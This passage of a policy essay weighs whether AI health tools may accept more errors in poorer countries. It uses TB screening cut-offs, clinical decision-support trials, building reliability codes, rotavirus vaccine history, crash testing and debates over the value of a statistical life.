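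Before a correct diagnosis can improve a patient's health, the officer has to act on the advice, and the patient has to buy and take the medicine or get to a hospital. The doctors who counted errors also relied on written records, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could make care appear to improve more than it did.

A company could truthfully say that existing care goes wrong in a third of visits or in 2% of them, depending on what it counts. If it compares the one-third figure with its own rate of patient harm, almost any system will look like an improvement. So a regulator should insist on the same measure for existing care and the AI system, preferably harm to patients.

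Comparing an AI tool with current care can mislead even when the same reviewers judge both. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors assess 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to press a button to consult an earlier version of the tool. The doctors found safety concerns in 37% of the officers' own notes, and severe or life-threatening ones in 9%. They judged the tool's advice potentially harmful in 7.8% of cases, and a major concern in 2.5%.

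This makes the tool look safer than the officers, but the effect on patients depends on what the officers do after reading its advice. The officers adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases. The tool reduced a risk in 118 records, although reviewers had found safety concerns in 547. It therefore probably did more good than harm, but by a much smaller margin than one would expect from its accuracy. Follow-up found no patients hurt by the harmful advice.

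### Chatbots that patients use alone

The argument from unmet need is strongest for people who have no clinician at all, but the trials provide the least evidence about them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two health centres in China. The chatbot took patients' histories, suggested diagnoses and ordered tests, which primary care staff would normally do. It worked as well when patients used it alone as when staff helped them, and specialists' consultations were 29% shorter than for patients who didn't use it. But every patient then saw a specialist, who could correct the chatbot's mistakes.

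In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments at a large Chinese hospital. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test. The researchers found no evidence of worse short-term outcomes, though patients with access said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

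The chatbot warned about side effects or other risks in 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a company could face legal trouble for recommending the wrong drug, while patients and hospitals pay for an unnecessary test. In effect, the developer had balanced missed illnesses against false alarms according to its own risk tolerance. A city hospital can provide the extra tests, but in a district without a laboratory, following the same advice might require a day's travel and a week of a family's income.

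Companies are already deploying medical chatbots without waiting for better evidence. *SIM-UT (2026)*, a framework for testing medical chatbots on simulated patients, describes WhatsApp health services in poorer countries, including one that coaches Kenyan women with diabetes. A user may mention an emergency during a routine chat, partly because people tell a machine things they would be embarrassed to tell a nurse. A developer may therefore need to set a limit on missed emergencies even for a service that only gives advice on diet.

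Where no trial exists, researchers can estimate m cheaply by putting the same questions to the system and to local health workers. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared the answers of five language models with those of local clinicians. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in Kenya with 507 written cases. Such tests don't show whether a patient will understand the answer or act on it. They also compare the system with clinicians, and many people who ask a chatbot for help don't have access to a clinician.

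### Choosing a cut-off for tuberculosis X-rays

Tuberculosis programmes already set their own limits on an AI system's mistakes. Software scores each chest X-ray for signs of the disease, often from 0 to 100, and everyone above a cut-off chosen by the programme gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test. A lower cut-off finds more cases but uses more tests.

Since 2021, WHO has recommended that computer-aided detection software may replace human readers in TB screening, but only for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the evidence as low-certainty. Anyone who screens positive should have a confirmatory test before treatment. WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice from EATG, a European HIV patients' group.

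WHO doesn't prescribe a single cut-off. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review with a WHO co-author, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) explain that each programme should decide what share of cases it wants to catch and use local data to find the cut-off that catches that share.

Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, did a simplified version of this in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila, where a truck with an X-ray machine screened up to 87 people a day. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose the software's cut-off score. Radiologists had been sending 35% of people for testing, so the team started at 25, which it expected to give about the same rate. The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from the truck,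 which is also about 35% of 87. After two weeks the software was sending more than 35% of people for testing, and the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later the team raised it to 32, after checking how many cases the higher cut-off would have missed.

| Cut-off score | Laboratory tests | Cases found | Tests saved per case missed, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | |
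| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 30 |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 17 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 6 |

Going from 28 to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven cases, or 2% of the total. After the change, about 17% of tests came back positive, so 402 tests on newly screened people would find about 70 cases, ten times as many as would have been missed. The team could compare cases missed with cases found, without putting a value on a life.

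The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases (26%), which the team considered unacceptable. To use all the saved tests, the truck would have had to X-ray about three and a half times as many people. The best cut-off therefore depends on whether the programme is short of tests or X-rays.

Tondo has a great deal of unmet need, but its programme was much stricter about missed cases than the manufacturer's default. It was looser about false alarms, since more than four in five of its tests came back negative. A general rule that places with more unmet need should accept more AI errors would fit Tondo's approach to false alarms but not its approach to missed cases.

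Investment also changes the best cut-off. The charity bought two more testing machines and hired technicians to run them, which let it keep a lower cut-off than it otherwise could have. WHO (2026) recommended new portable tests that cost less than half as much as many existing ones. With cheaper tests, a programme can afford to test people with lower scores and so miss fewer cases.

People who scored below the cut-off and had no symptoms gave no sample, so nobody knows how many cases the programme missed. The scores also change meaning when the manufacturer updates the software. Experts told the Manila team that version 7 would need a lower cut-off than version 6, and *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a study in rural South Africa, reports that the researchers had to adjust their cut-off between versions 5 and 6. So a regulator should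 set the limit as a share of missed cases and have programmes recalculate the matching score after each update.

### Where need is a weak argument

Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, of the deaths in poorer countries that health care could have prevented, 60% are of people who had reached the health system but received poor care. Companies and officials often describe the alternative to AI as no care at all, but for these patients m is the error rate of a nurse or clinical officer. That rate may be high, but it is well below the error rate with no care.

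A health system can often improve that care without AI. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added reminders to its electronic records, based on fixed decision trees instead of a language model. Within a year, the reminders and other quality work had helped raise the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. If similar measures cut existing errors from 10% to 5% in the earlier example, the longest wait worth accepting for the better AI system would rise from 15 months to 40. The fair comparison is therefore with the best care patients could realistically get over the same period, and whoever can provide that care may also have a duty to do so.

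Failures also do more harm where people have no alternative. Brian Gillo, a researcher writing for the Global Center on AI Governance, describes a farmer in rural Kenya whom an AI credit score wrongly labels as high risk. Elsewhere he could try another lender, but the local savings cooperative may be the only one he can reach.

This objection is weaker when the AI system is compared with existing care. If an untreated illness does twice as much damage in a place without a hospital, it does so whether the AI system missed the illness or nobody looked for it. Misses by the system and misses under existing care both count double, so the comparison comes out the same. Weak backup does tighten the limit when regulators cap the risk to each person or balance harm against cost, because the limit then depends directly on the harm per failure.

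The comparison also changes if the system's errors are worse than having no advice. A mother who would have walked to a clinic with a feverish child may stay at home because a chatbot reassured her. If each of the system's errors does twice as much harm as an error in existing care, a system with a 4% error rate is worth releasing only where existing care goes wrong more than 8% of the time. In the place with a 10% rate, the longest wait worth accepting for the better version rises to more than three years.

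A system may also make more errors in poor countries than its developer measured at home. Reviewers of Penda's earlier tool found that it misread local abbreviations, taking "FGC" (fair general condition) for female genital circumcision. It also flagged as abnormal an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Nguyen and colleagues report that X-ray software tends to raise more false alarms for people who have had tuberculosis before and can miss cases in people with HIV. Both groups are larger where tuberculosis is common. Gillo adds that language tools underperform in African languages even when their benchmark scores look reasonable.

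The drop in accuracy varies a lot, however. In the same review, 99% of the tool's advice agreed with Kenyan guidelines, and reviewers found only seven responses out of 1,469 that didn't suit the patient's circumstances. But the tool was working from notes by trained staff in city clinics. A farmer describing chest pain by voice in Somali is a much harder test, and a ministry can infer little about the error rate for such patients from the rate in Nairobi. If the true rate for them is 12% instead of 4%, the system is worse than existing care that goes wrong in 10% of cases, and the argument from need becomes a reason not to release it.

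*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes that clinicians list critical failures in advance and let any of them block a release, whatever the average performance. In its invented example, a Somali-language service for patients recovering from surgery can't go ahead because it misses one warning sign. This rule protects people whose harm an average would hide, but it ignores how patients would fare without the service. Where they would otherwise get no follow-up, blocking the service after a single miss could cause more deaths than it prevents, so a limit on the rate of critical misses would make more sense.

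Finally, a cheap and mediocre system can delay something better. A finance minister may decide that a district with a chatbot no longer needs a clinic, or a ministry may put off buying an improved version because the old one still works. Suppose releasing now delays the better version by D years beyond the T years it would have taken anyway. Releasing now is still right if:

T(m − p1) > D(p1 − p2)

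With the earlier error rates and a better version one year away, releasing now is worthwhile where existing care goes wrong in 10% of cases, as long as it delays the better version by no more than three extra years. Where existing care goes wrong in 5% of cases, an extra delay of more than six months makes the release a mistake. If the better option is a clinic, p2 might be close to zero and the delay could last a decade, so by the same calculation, releasing a chatbot may be a mistake even if it is better than nothing.

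Reliance on AI could also make existing care worse. The trial's researchers worry that clinicians who rely on the tool for long enough may lose some of their skills, which would leave patients worse off whenever the system is down. So far, the evidence from Penda suggests that officers were learning from the tool instead. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

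## Fields where safety standards already differ between countries

Few countries have yet had to decide whether to accept an AI system that another country has rejected, but engineers, vaccine regulators and car makers have faced similar choices for decades. Building codes differ mostly because some countries are poorer, and vaccine rules differ mostly because some countries have more disease and less treatment. Car safety differed between countries for a long time, mainly because nobody published the differences.

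### Buildings, bridges and dams

National code committees decide how strong a building must be. Many draw on a common method for pricing safety, the *Life Quality Index*, which Mahesh Pandey and Jatin Nathwani introduced in the 1990s. It combines income per person, G, with life expectancy, E:

L = G^q × E

The exponent q expresses how much people care about income compared with time. Engineers estimate it as q = w/(1 − w), where w is the share of life spent working, so someone who works for a sixth of their life has a q of 0.2.

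A safety measure costs some income and adds some life expectancy. It is worth having as long as L doesn't fall, and the most a society should pay is the sum that leaves L unchanged:

justified spending = K × income × proportional gain in life expectancy, where K = 1/q

In the standard illustration, given by Knibbe, Steenbergen and colleagues (2025) in *Using the Life Quality Index as indicator for Social Life Cycle Assessment*, the index's exponent on income, q, is 0.2, so living 1 percent longer makes up for losing 5 percent of income. Suppose a stricter building code adds one day to an 80-year life. That day justifies spending about 7 dollars per person per year in a country with an income of 40,000 dollars per person, and about 34 cents in a country with a twentieth of that income.

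This is the VSL formula, u(c)/u'(c), with utility set to income raised to the power q. The income elasticity is the sum of relative risk aversion, which is 1 − q, and a second term, q, so it is exactly one for any q. The index's strict proportionality to income therefore follows from the choice of utility function rather than from measurement.

To get a value per death prevented, engineers multiply G/q by a number from the country's mortality tables that converts a lower death rate into longer lives. Lentz (2007), in *Acceptability of Civil Engineering Decisions Involving Human Consequences*, published the results for 17 countries. Here are five of them, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power:

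| Country | Income per person, after investment | Share of life spent working | Value per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 28,900 | 8.7% | 2.95 million |
| United States | 30,000 | 11.6% | 2.42 million |
| Italy | 20,700 | 8.2% | 2.21 million |
| Japan | 20,400 | 10.3% | 1.71 million |
| Czech Republic | 11,100 | 12.9% | 0.76 million |

Norwegians had 2.6 times the income of Czechs, but the index gave their lives nearly four times the value, with the rest of the gap due to working hours. The index treats long hours as a sign that people prefer money to time, so it gives lives in Japan a lower value than lives in Italy, where income is almost the same. The acceptable collapse rate for buildings would therefore be somewhat higher in Japan.

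That inference assumes people can choose how much they work. Many poor people can't, and the index would assign a lower value to the lives of those who work long hours to buy food, both because their income is low and because their hours are long. Lentz's list includes no low-income country, so the index is least tested in the places where it would loosen standards most. A South African thesis, *Reliability based optimization of concrete structural components*, notes particular difficulties in deriving the figure there. Even in rich countries, the index gives values well below those from wage studies, which Lentz reports at 6 to 8 million dollars in one large review.

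#### From a value to a failure rate

*General principles on reliability for structures* (ISO 2394), published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2015, says in its introduction that countries can adapt it according to their "economic capacity and preferences". The designer looks for the lowest total cost over the structure's lifetime, including the cost of failures, and then checks that the design meets a minimum level of safety based on the value placed on preventing a death.

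Bushinskaya and Timashev, in *Reliability Based Design of Civil and Industrial Engineering Structures*, set out how the minimum works. It depends on the ratio

k = yearly cost of extra strength / (value per death prevented × deaths per collapse)

and the highest acceptable chance of failure in a year is roughly a fifth of k. ISO sorts structures into bands. Where saving lives is cheap, the minimum is a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. Where it is moderately expensive the limit loosens to 1 in 10,000, and where it is very expensive to 1 in 1,000. If extra strength costs the same everywhere, a country with a twentieth of the income has a k twenty times higher, which moves a typical building by about one band.

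Knibbe and colleagues work through the example of an imaginary steel beam in a Dutch office, using a value of 6.6 million euros per death prevented. The beam that is cheapest over its lifetime costs 508 euros and has a 2.2 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. The minimum safety standard allows about 1.3 in 100,000, which a 625-euro beam achieves, so an extra 117 euros cuts the chance of failure roughly 170-fold. A country with a twentieth of the Dutch income, paying the same for steel, could accept about 1 in 4,000, but the cheapest beam's chance of failure would still be about nine times too high. When safety costs this little, even a very low value of life rules out the worst designs.

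The number of people at risk can also matter more than their income. Bushinskaya and Timashev calculated the failure rate limit for apartment blocks in Russia's Sverdlovsk region, where income was about $9,600 per person. They valued each death prevented at $536,000, or $732,000 with a lower discount rate. Even the lower value led to a limit of about 2 in a million a year, stricter than for the Dutch beam, because a collapsing apartment block would kill many more people. Russia's standard still follows the 1998 edition of ISO 2394, which predates this method.

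Owners have to meet the minimum standard even when it costs them money. *Macroeconomic Aspects of Maintenance Optimization of Critical Infrastructures* (Timashev and Bushinskaya, 2020) describes a private American toll bridge whose owner would make the most profit by overhauling it every 8 years, but the Life Quality Index requires an overhaul at least every 7.7 years. In a poorer country, the same owner would easily meet the standard and could keep the savings. The paper justifies the criterion with the Kaldor-Hicks test, so the method doesn't require that drivers get a lower toll in return for the extra risk.

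Actual codes differ for many reasons besides income. *Target reliability indices for existing quay walls* (Roubos, Allaix and colleagues, 2019) compares targets from several codes. For the most dangerous failures they list, the European code aims for about 1 in 10 million a year and ISO for about 1 in 800,000, a gap of more than ten times, although engineers from rich countries largely wrote both. The paper also recommends different limits within a single port. A new commercial quay wall in Rotterdam should have a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 3,000, but an old one needs repair only when its probability passes about 1 in 290, because strengthening an existing wall costs much more than building a strong one.

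Proposed criteria for Chinese dams make the same distinction. *Methodology for Establishing Risk Criteria for Dams in Developing Countries* objects that such countries have few risk criteria of their own. It proposes one limit on an individual's risk of death for existing dams and another for new ones, and sets limits on large disasters according to reservoir size. The criteria reflect social and economic conditions as well as engineering ones, so a developing country's engineers are trying to set their own tolerance instead of scaling down another country's.

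A written standard may have little effect if nobody enforces it. More than nine in ten people who die in earthquakes live in developing countries, and poor construction is a large part of the reason. Kenny finds in *Why Do People Die in Earthquakes?* that building regulations there often have little impact, perhaps because of weak capacity and corruption. He suggests short rules that cover only the riskiest structures and that non-experts can check.

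### Vaccines and medicines

In August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another, among vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors to stop using the vaccine, and that October its maker, Wyeth, withdrew it.

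Trudy Murphy and colleagues at the CDC later compared 429 infants with the obstruction to 1,763 without it, and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Other experts settled on about 1 in 10,000. American hospitals can usually treat the condition, and few children in the United States die of it.

Rotavirus killed between 20 and 60 American children a year at the time. Worldwide it killed about 440,000 a year, roughly one in every 300 children born, and nearly all of these deaths were in poor countries. If the vaccine prevents half of rotavirus deaths, and every bowel obstruction it causes in a poor country is fatal because no surgeon is available, then vaccinating a million infants there prevents about 1,700 deaths and causes about 100. In the United States, a million vaccinations prevent at most 15 deaths and cause 100 obstructions, of which perhaps one is fatal.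 The vaccine probably prevented more deaths than it caused even there, but it sent healthy babies to surgery to prevent an illness that hospitals could mostly treat with fluids, and officials worried that parents would lose trust in other vaccines.

The bioethicist Charles Weijer argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000 that the benefits of the RotaShield vaccine might well outweigh its risks for children in developing countries, and that research there should continue. WHO met in Geneva that February to discuss the question. Some of the resistance came from the countries that stood to gain, where health officials doubted that they could defend giving their own children a vaccine that Americans had rejected as unsafe. Nobody had shown how well it worked in the poorest places or how often it would cause bowel obstructions there. The dispute was about double standards, like the one over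 HIV drug trials a few years earlier. No poor country adopted the vaccine, and Wyeth stopped making it.

Rotarix and RotaTeq, the two vaccines that replaced RotaShield, each went through a trial with more than 60,000 infants. WHO recommended rotavirus vaccination for every country in 2009, ten years after RotaShield was withdrawn. About four million children died of rotavirus in that time. RotaShield would have reached poor countries slowly and worked less well there, so it could have saved only some of them, but even a tenth would be 400,000 children.

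The new rotavirus vaccines also carried a small risk of the same bowel obstruction. In Mexico and Brazil, Manish Patel and colleagues found about one extra case for every 51,000 to 68,000 vaccinated infants. They estimated that vaccination caused five deaths a year in the two countries and prevented about 1,300. A later study in seven African countries found no increase in obstructions. A product's performance can also be a misleading guide to its value. In African trials, Rotarix prevented 77 percent of severe rotavirus illness in South Africa and only 49 percent in Malawi, but it prevented more cases per hundred infants in Malawi because rotavirus was much more common there.

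WHO now has a looser standard for rotavirus vaccination than the United States. The vaccine can cause a bowel obstruction, which is more common in older infants, so the CDC says that children should get the first dose before they are 15 weeks old. WHO used to give similar advice, but in many poor countries children come late for their vaccinations and would miss out. Patel and colleagues calculated that dropping the age limits in poorer countries would prevent another 47,200 rotavirus deaths a year and cause 294 more deaths from obstruction, or about 160 lives saved for each one lost. WHO dropped the limits in 2013. The vaccine is the same in both places, and WHO could justify the looser standard without valuing African children's lives less.

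#### A European opinion for use elsewhere

Since 2004 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been able to assess medicines intended for use outside the European Union, in cooperation with WHO. The route, now called EU-Medicines for all, covers products against diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. The EMA examines the quality of the evidence and the manufacturing as strictly as it would for a medicine used in the EU, but weighs benefits against risks for the people who would use the product. It then gives an opinion, and each country's regulator decides whether to authorise the product.

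A vaginal ring that releases the drug dapivirine to protect women from HIV cut infections by roughly 30 percent in two large African trials, far less than daily pills can when women take them reliably. The EMA gave the ring a positive opinion in 2020, and several African regulators approved it. Its developer withdrew the American application in 2021, after the FDA indicated that approval was unlikely given the other options American women had. Both agencies had the same trials to consider, but they compared the ring with different alternatives.

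The EMA's 2015 opinion on the malaria vaccine Mosquirix shows how officials can handle doubts about safety. The main trial had found more meningitis among vaccinated children, and a later analysis found more deaths among vaccinated girls. Both findings could have been due to chance. WHO asked for a large pilot programme before general use, and Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began vaccinating in 2019. The pilots didn't confirm either problem, and deaths among children of the eligible age fell by about 13 percent. WHO recommended the vaccine in 2021. The delay did harm, but the three countries got a vaccine they needed while finding out whether it was safe.

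### Cars

A car maker can sell a model under the same name in many countries but equip it differently from one country to another. Global NCAP, a British charity that supports crash-testing programmes around the world, buys and crash-tests such cars. In January 2014 it published results for the basic Indian versions of five popular small cars, none of which had airbags. At 64 kilometres an hour, all five got zero stars out of five for protecting adults.

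The cars failed for different reasons. The bodies of the Tata Nano, the Hyundai i10 and the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800 gave way, and Global NCAP thought airbags alone would not have helped much. The Ford Figo and the Volkswagen Polo kept their shape, so they mainly lacked airbags. Volkswagen stopped selling the Polo without airbags in India, and the version with two airbags got four stars.

The Nano's makers could argue that a very cheap car was safer for families who would otherwise ride four to a scooter, and they may be right. Volkswagen could not make that argument for the basic Polo, which already had a strong body but lacked the airbags that the company fitted elsewhere. Suppose two airbags add 150 dollars to the price and prevent one death for every 2,000 cars over the cars' lifetimes (invented figures). Each death prevented would then cost 300,000 dollars, which a buyer with a lower value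 of a statistical life (VSL) might reasonably decline to pay. But people who buy new cars in India are much richer than the average Indian, so a VSL based on national income would understate what they would pay. Until the tests, these buyers also had little way of knowing how much safety they were giving up.

In 2016 Global NCAP and its partners crashed a new Nissan Tsuru into a new Nissan Versa, with each car travelling at about 64 kilometres an hour. The Tsuru, sold cheaply in Mexico, was an early-1990s design without airbags. The Versa was on sale in the United States. Readings from the dummy in the Tsuru indicated injuries that would probably have killed a driver, while those from the dummy in the Versa did not. Around the same time, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru in 2017.

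India's government required new models to pass a frontal crash test from October 2017, at a lower speed than Global NCAP's, and extended the requirement to all cars in 2019. It later made front airbags compulsory and in 2023 started its own star ratings. In December 2018 the Tata Nexon became the first car made and sold in India to get five stars from Global NCAP, less than five years after Tata's Nano got none. Publicity from Global NCAP's ratings was probably not the only cause of these changes, since the government was already working on crash rules. National death counts cannot show how many lives the changes saved, because most people who die on Indian roads are on motorcycles or on foot.

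### What carries over to AI

Vaccines are the closest of these fields to the health advice service. A regulator can judge the system for the people who will use it, and Malawi's experience with Rotarix suggests that a less accurate system may still do more good in a country with greater need. But medical AI has no equivalent of the EMA's route, in which a foreign agency checks the evidence to a common standard and leaves the final judgement to the country where the product will be used. Kenya's device regulator decided that the Penda tool fell outside its remit, and no foreign agency offers Kenya such a check.

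Many poor countries also import most of their AI systems, as they do their cars and vaccines, and a company could run a smaller, cheaper model in one market than in another under the same brand name. Users would find that harder to spot than a missing airbag. Outsiders could copy Global NCAP by putting the same medical questions to the same service in several countries and languages, then publishing the results side by side. They would not need a law or the company's cooperation. Kenny's advice on inspection also applies to AI. A ministry with few specialists could check a handful of things any nurse can recognise, such as whether the service sends a child with a stiff neck and fever to hospital.

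A poor country that adopts a rich country's building or car standards pays more for every unit, because each building needs extra steel for stronger beams and each car needs its own airbags. By contrast, another copy of a safer AI model costs almost nothing, so low income is a reason to economise only on what the company has to buy for each use or place, such as computing power or nurses' time.

Software can also change after release. Rotterdam's old quay walls get a looser limit because strengthening them is expensive. A developer can often correct a software fault in every country on the same day, so there is less reason to give an AI system a lenient limit merely because it is already in use. Each update also makes earlier test results less reliable, as with the tuberculosis software.

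Regulators could set a limit for vaccines because each dose is the same as the last, but the rate was still hard to measure. Before RotaShield's approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had a bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who got a placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance. Confirming a limit of 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 uses with no cases. If the health service changed its model six times a year and had to confirm that limit each time, someone would have to check 360,000 consultations a year, more than a third of the poor country's total. A ministry could require the company to keep a tested version running and replace it only once a year, but patients would then wait longer for improvements, including fixes for faults the tests missed.

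## Whether different standards for richer and poorer people are fair

WHO's decision to drop the age limits on rotavirus vaccination in poorer countries was easy to defend because the children who ran the extra risk were also the ones the vaccine protected. A company's decision to sell a weaker AI system in poorer countries is harder to defend, since the gains may go to people who run none of the risk. Several arguments for and against setting different standards for richer and poorer people are weaker than they seem.

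### Making people buy safety they don't want

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, has made the best-known case for letting standards vary with income. Sunstein, in *Valuing Life* (2004), proposed that American regulators use a higher value of a statistical life (VSL) for rules that mainly protect the rich and a lower one for rules that mainly protect the poor. His argument from welfare, which Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, sets out at length, goes roughly like this:

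1. Someone who has to buy a thing for more than they would willingly pay ends up worse off.
2. Poor people would pay less than rich people for the same cut in risk.
3. So a safety standard based on what rich people would pay makes poor people worse off, if they have to pay for it.

In Sunstein's example, people who earn less than 30,000 dollars a year would each pay 45 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, while the national median is 90. He compares a rule that costs everyone 90 dollars to making everyone buy a Volvo. The rule costs each poor person 45 dollars more than the protection is worth to them, money they might have spent on food or on removing a bigger risk.

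The argument from autonomy leads to the same conclusion without any claim about what makes people better off. People are entitled to decide how to spend their own money, as long as they know what they are choosing. If someone turns down extra safety at a given price, a regulator who makes them buy it is overriding a choice that was theirs to make.

But many people are poor because of injustice, and it seems wrong to treat their low willingness to pay for safety as a free choice. Sunstein grants that the poverty may be unjust, but replies that making poor people pay for as much safety as rich people would buy only leaves them poorer, and that a government that wants them to be safer should subsidise safety or give them cash.

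That is a good reply when poor people pay for the safety themselves, but it doesn't justify a looser standard when a company would bear the cost. Sunstein's *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2023) explains that using the national average VSL harms poor car buyers if buyers pay the whole cost of a safety rule, but helps building workers if wealthy customers pay for the rule that protects them. A company that keeps the $4.6 million it saves on the looser health advice service is in the same position as the wealthy customers.

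Economists also have to choose between asking what people would pay to remove a risk and asking what they would want in return for putting up with it. Income limits what someone can pay, but not what they can ask for. Sunstein illustrates the gap with people who would pay 25 dollars to remove an existing risk but demand 100 to take on a new one of the same size. Asking patients what they would pay assumes that the company may impose the risk unless they buy it off. If patients have a right to the safer system, the company should ask what they would accept to give it up. In the poor country, they would pay about one dollar per consultation to avoid the looser system. If they would want four dollars to accept it, the company would have to hand over nearly all of the 4.60 it saves. (Wage studies show no such gap, as Sunstein notes, so four may be far too high for a risk this small.)

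Both arguments also assume that people choose for themselves, but hardly anyone chooses a failure rate, because a regulator or a company picks one for everybody. A threshold based on Kenya's average income wouldn't respect the choices of the much poorer Kenyans in the GiveWell survey either. Consistently setting thresholds by income would give Nairobi's surgeons a safer chatbot than the city's street vendors would get. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost-Benefit Analysis* argues that Sunstein's approach would limit toxins in caviar more strictly than toxins in poor people's food. Sunstein accepts such differences in principle, and says regulators use a single number because they lack data and most rules are broad. Anyone who finds these differences unacceptable within a country needs a reason to accept them between countries.

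A company could come closer to letting individuals choose by selling both a basic version and a more careful one. But buyers would have to understand the difference, and many of the survey's respondents struggled with small probabilities. Sunstein wants regulators to correct for such mistakes. He also considers the worry that deprived people stop wanting what they have never had, but sees little reason to think this distorts choices about small risks. He was writing about American regulation, and the worry is more serious for people in a village that has never had a doctor.

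Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, doubts that outsiders can reliably judge poor people's attitudes to risk. The same person may be cautious about crops and bold about medicine. A company has an incentive to take more risk than the people affected would, and people who need a deal have an incentive to seem less cautious than they are. Jonker also finds too little evidence to conclude that people in developing countries are naturally more cautious than others. He argues that a company that can't involve the people affected should be especially careful about losses to the most vulnerable, because one bad loss can trap a household in poverty. Applied to the health service, that would mean a stricter limit on failures that leave a patient unable to work.

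### Equal concern

Legal Planet's *Should We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality?* (2023) defends the American practice of using the same VSL for rich and poor. Applied to safety thresholds, the argument is:

1. A society has a duty to devote equal resources to protecting each member's life.
2. A looser threshold for poorer members devotes fewer resources to protecting theirs.
3. So the looser threshold is unfair.

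An economist would object that a government can spend equally on everyone and still let poor people take their share as food or schooling instead of safety. That works only if poor people actually receive the food or schooling, and looser safety rules rarely come with either.

The duty also holds between a society and its own members, and a company in California has no such tie to patients in Malawi. Still, even a modest duty to treat people's lives alike is a problem for a company that funds separate systems from one safety budget. In the earlier calculation, the company spent 11.4 million dollars a year on the rich country's system and 6.7 million on the poor country's, and about 12 people died each year, nearly all of them in the poor country. If it split the same money equally, both systems would cause a harmful failure about 12 times in 100,000 uses, and between two and three people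 would die each year. The unequal split prevents one death in the rich country but allows ten more in the poor one. The company can reply that rich patients paid for their extra safety, which is a serious answer if each country's users fund their own system.

Equal concern for people can allow different standards. A doctor who cares equally about two patients may give the sicker one a riskier drug. Similarly, a regulator who cared equally about patients in both countries would release the health service only in the poor one, because in the rich one it would cause more deaths than it prevented. A single rule that kept it out of both would neglect the poor country's patients. Equality is therefore a reason not to loosen standards because people are poor, but it can be a reason to loosen them when people have no alternative.

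### The World Bank memo

In December 1991 a memo signed by the World Bank's chief economist, Lawrence Summers, circulated at the Bank. The text printed by CounterPunch (1999) raises the question of whether the Bank should encourage more migration of polluting industries to poor countries, and gives three reasons to do so. First, pollution that damages health costs people their earnings, so the cost is lowest where wages are lowest. The memo describes the logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country as "impeccable". Second, the first units of pollution probably do the least damage, so clean places can absorb some with little harm. Third, people care more about a clean environment as they get richer. For example, a pollutant that slightly raises the risk of prostate cancer matters more where men live long enough to get it.

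EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers' Principle* (2013) recounts that *The Economist* obtained the memo in February 1992 and found its language crass. The Christian Science Monitor's *South Americans Shut Door on Toxic Imports* described a furore in Latin America and reported that a Brazilian official, partly in response, said his country would propose a ban on the international trade in toxic waste. According to Wikipedia's *Summers memo*, Lant Pritchett, who worked under Summers, later said that he had written the memo as sarcasm, that Summers had only signed it, and that whoever leaked it had removed the context. Reporters were still asking Summers about it in 2001, when Harvard chose him as its president.

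Whatever Pritchett intended, the reasoning is close to the case for accepting more AI failures where the VSL is low. The economist Joan Martínez-Alier summed it up as "the poor sell cheap". The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson replied that the argument looks purely economic but fails without its moral assumptions. One is that lost earnings measure how bad it is to fall ill, which would mean a retired woman's cancer counts as no loss. Another is the Kaldor-Hicks idea that it doesn't matter who gets the gains. But if a factory owner receives the money while poor neighbours breathe the smoke, those neighbours haven't sold anything.

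Critics of the memo need to answer the warning in its closing paragraph that objections based on rights or imperfect markets would apply to almost everything the Bank recommended on trade. Low wages also attract clothing factories, and many people think those factories help. But factory workers choose the job and get a wage, while people downwind of a waste dump neither choose it nor get paid for it. Users of an AI health service are somewhere in between, because they choose to use it and get advice in return but usually don't know how often it fails.

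### Exploitation, and what a ban would do

A patient can agree to a deal, gain from it and still have a complaint about it. The argument from exploitation runs:

1. It is wrong to use someone's lack of alternatives to give them a much worse deal than you could easily offer.
2. A company that holds back a safer version because its users have nowhere else to go is doing this.
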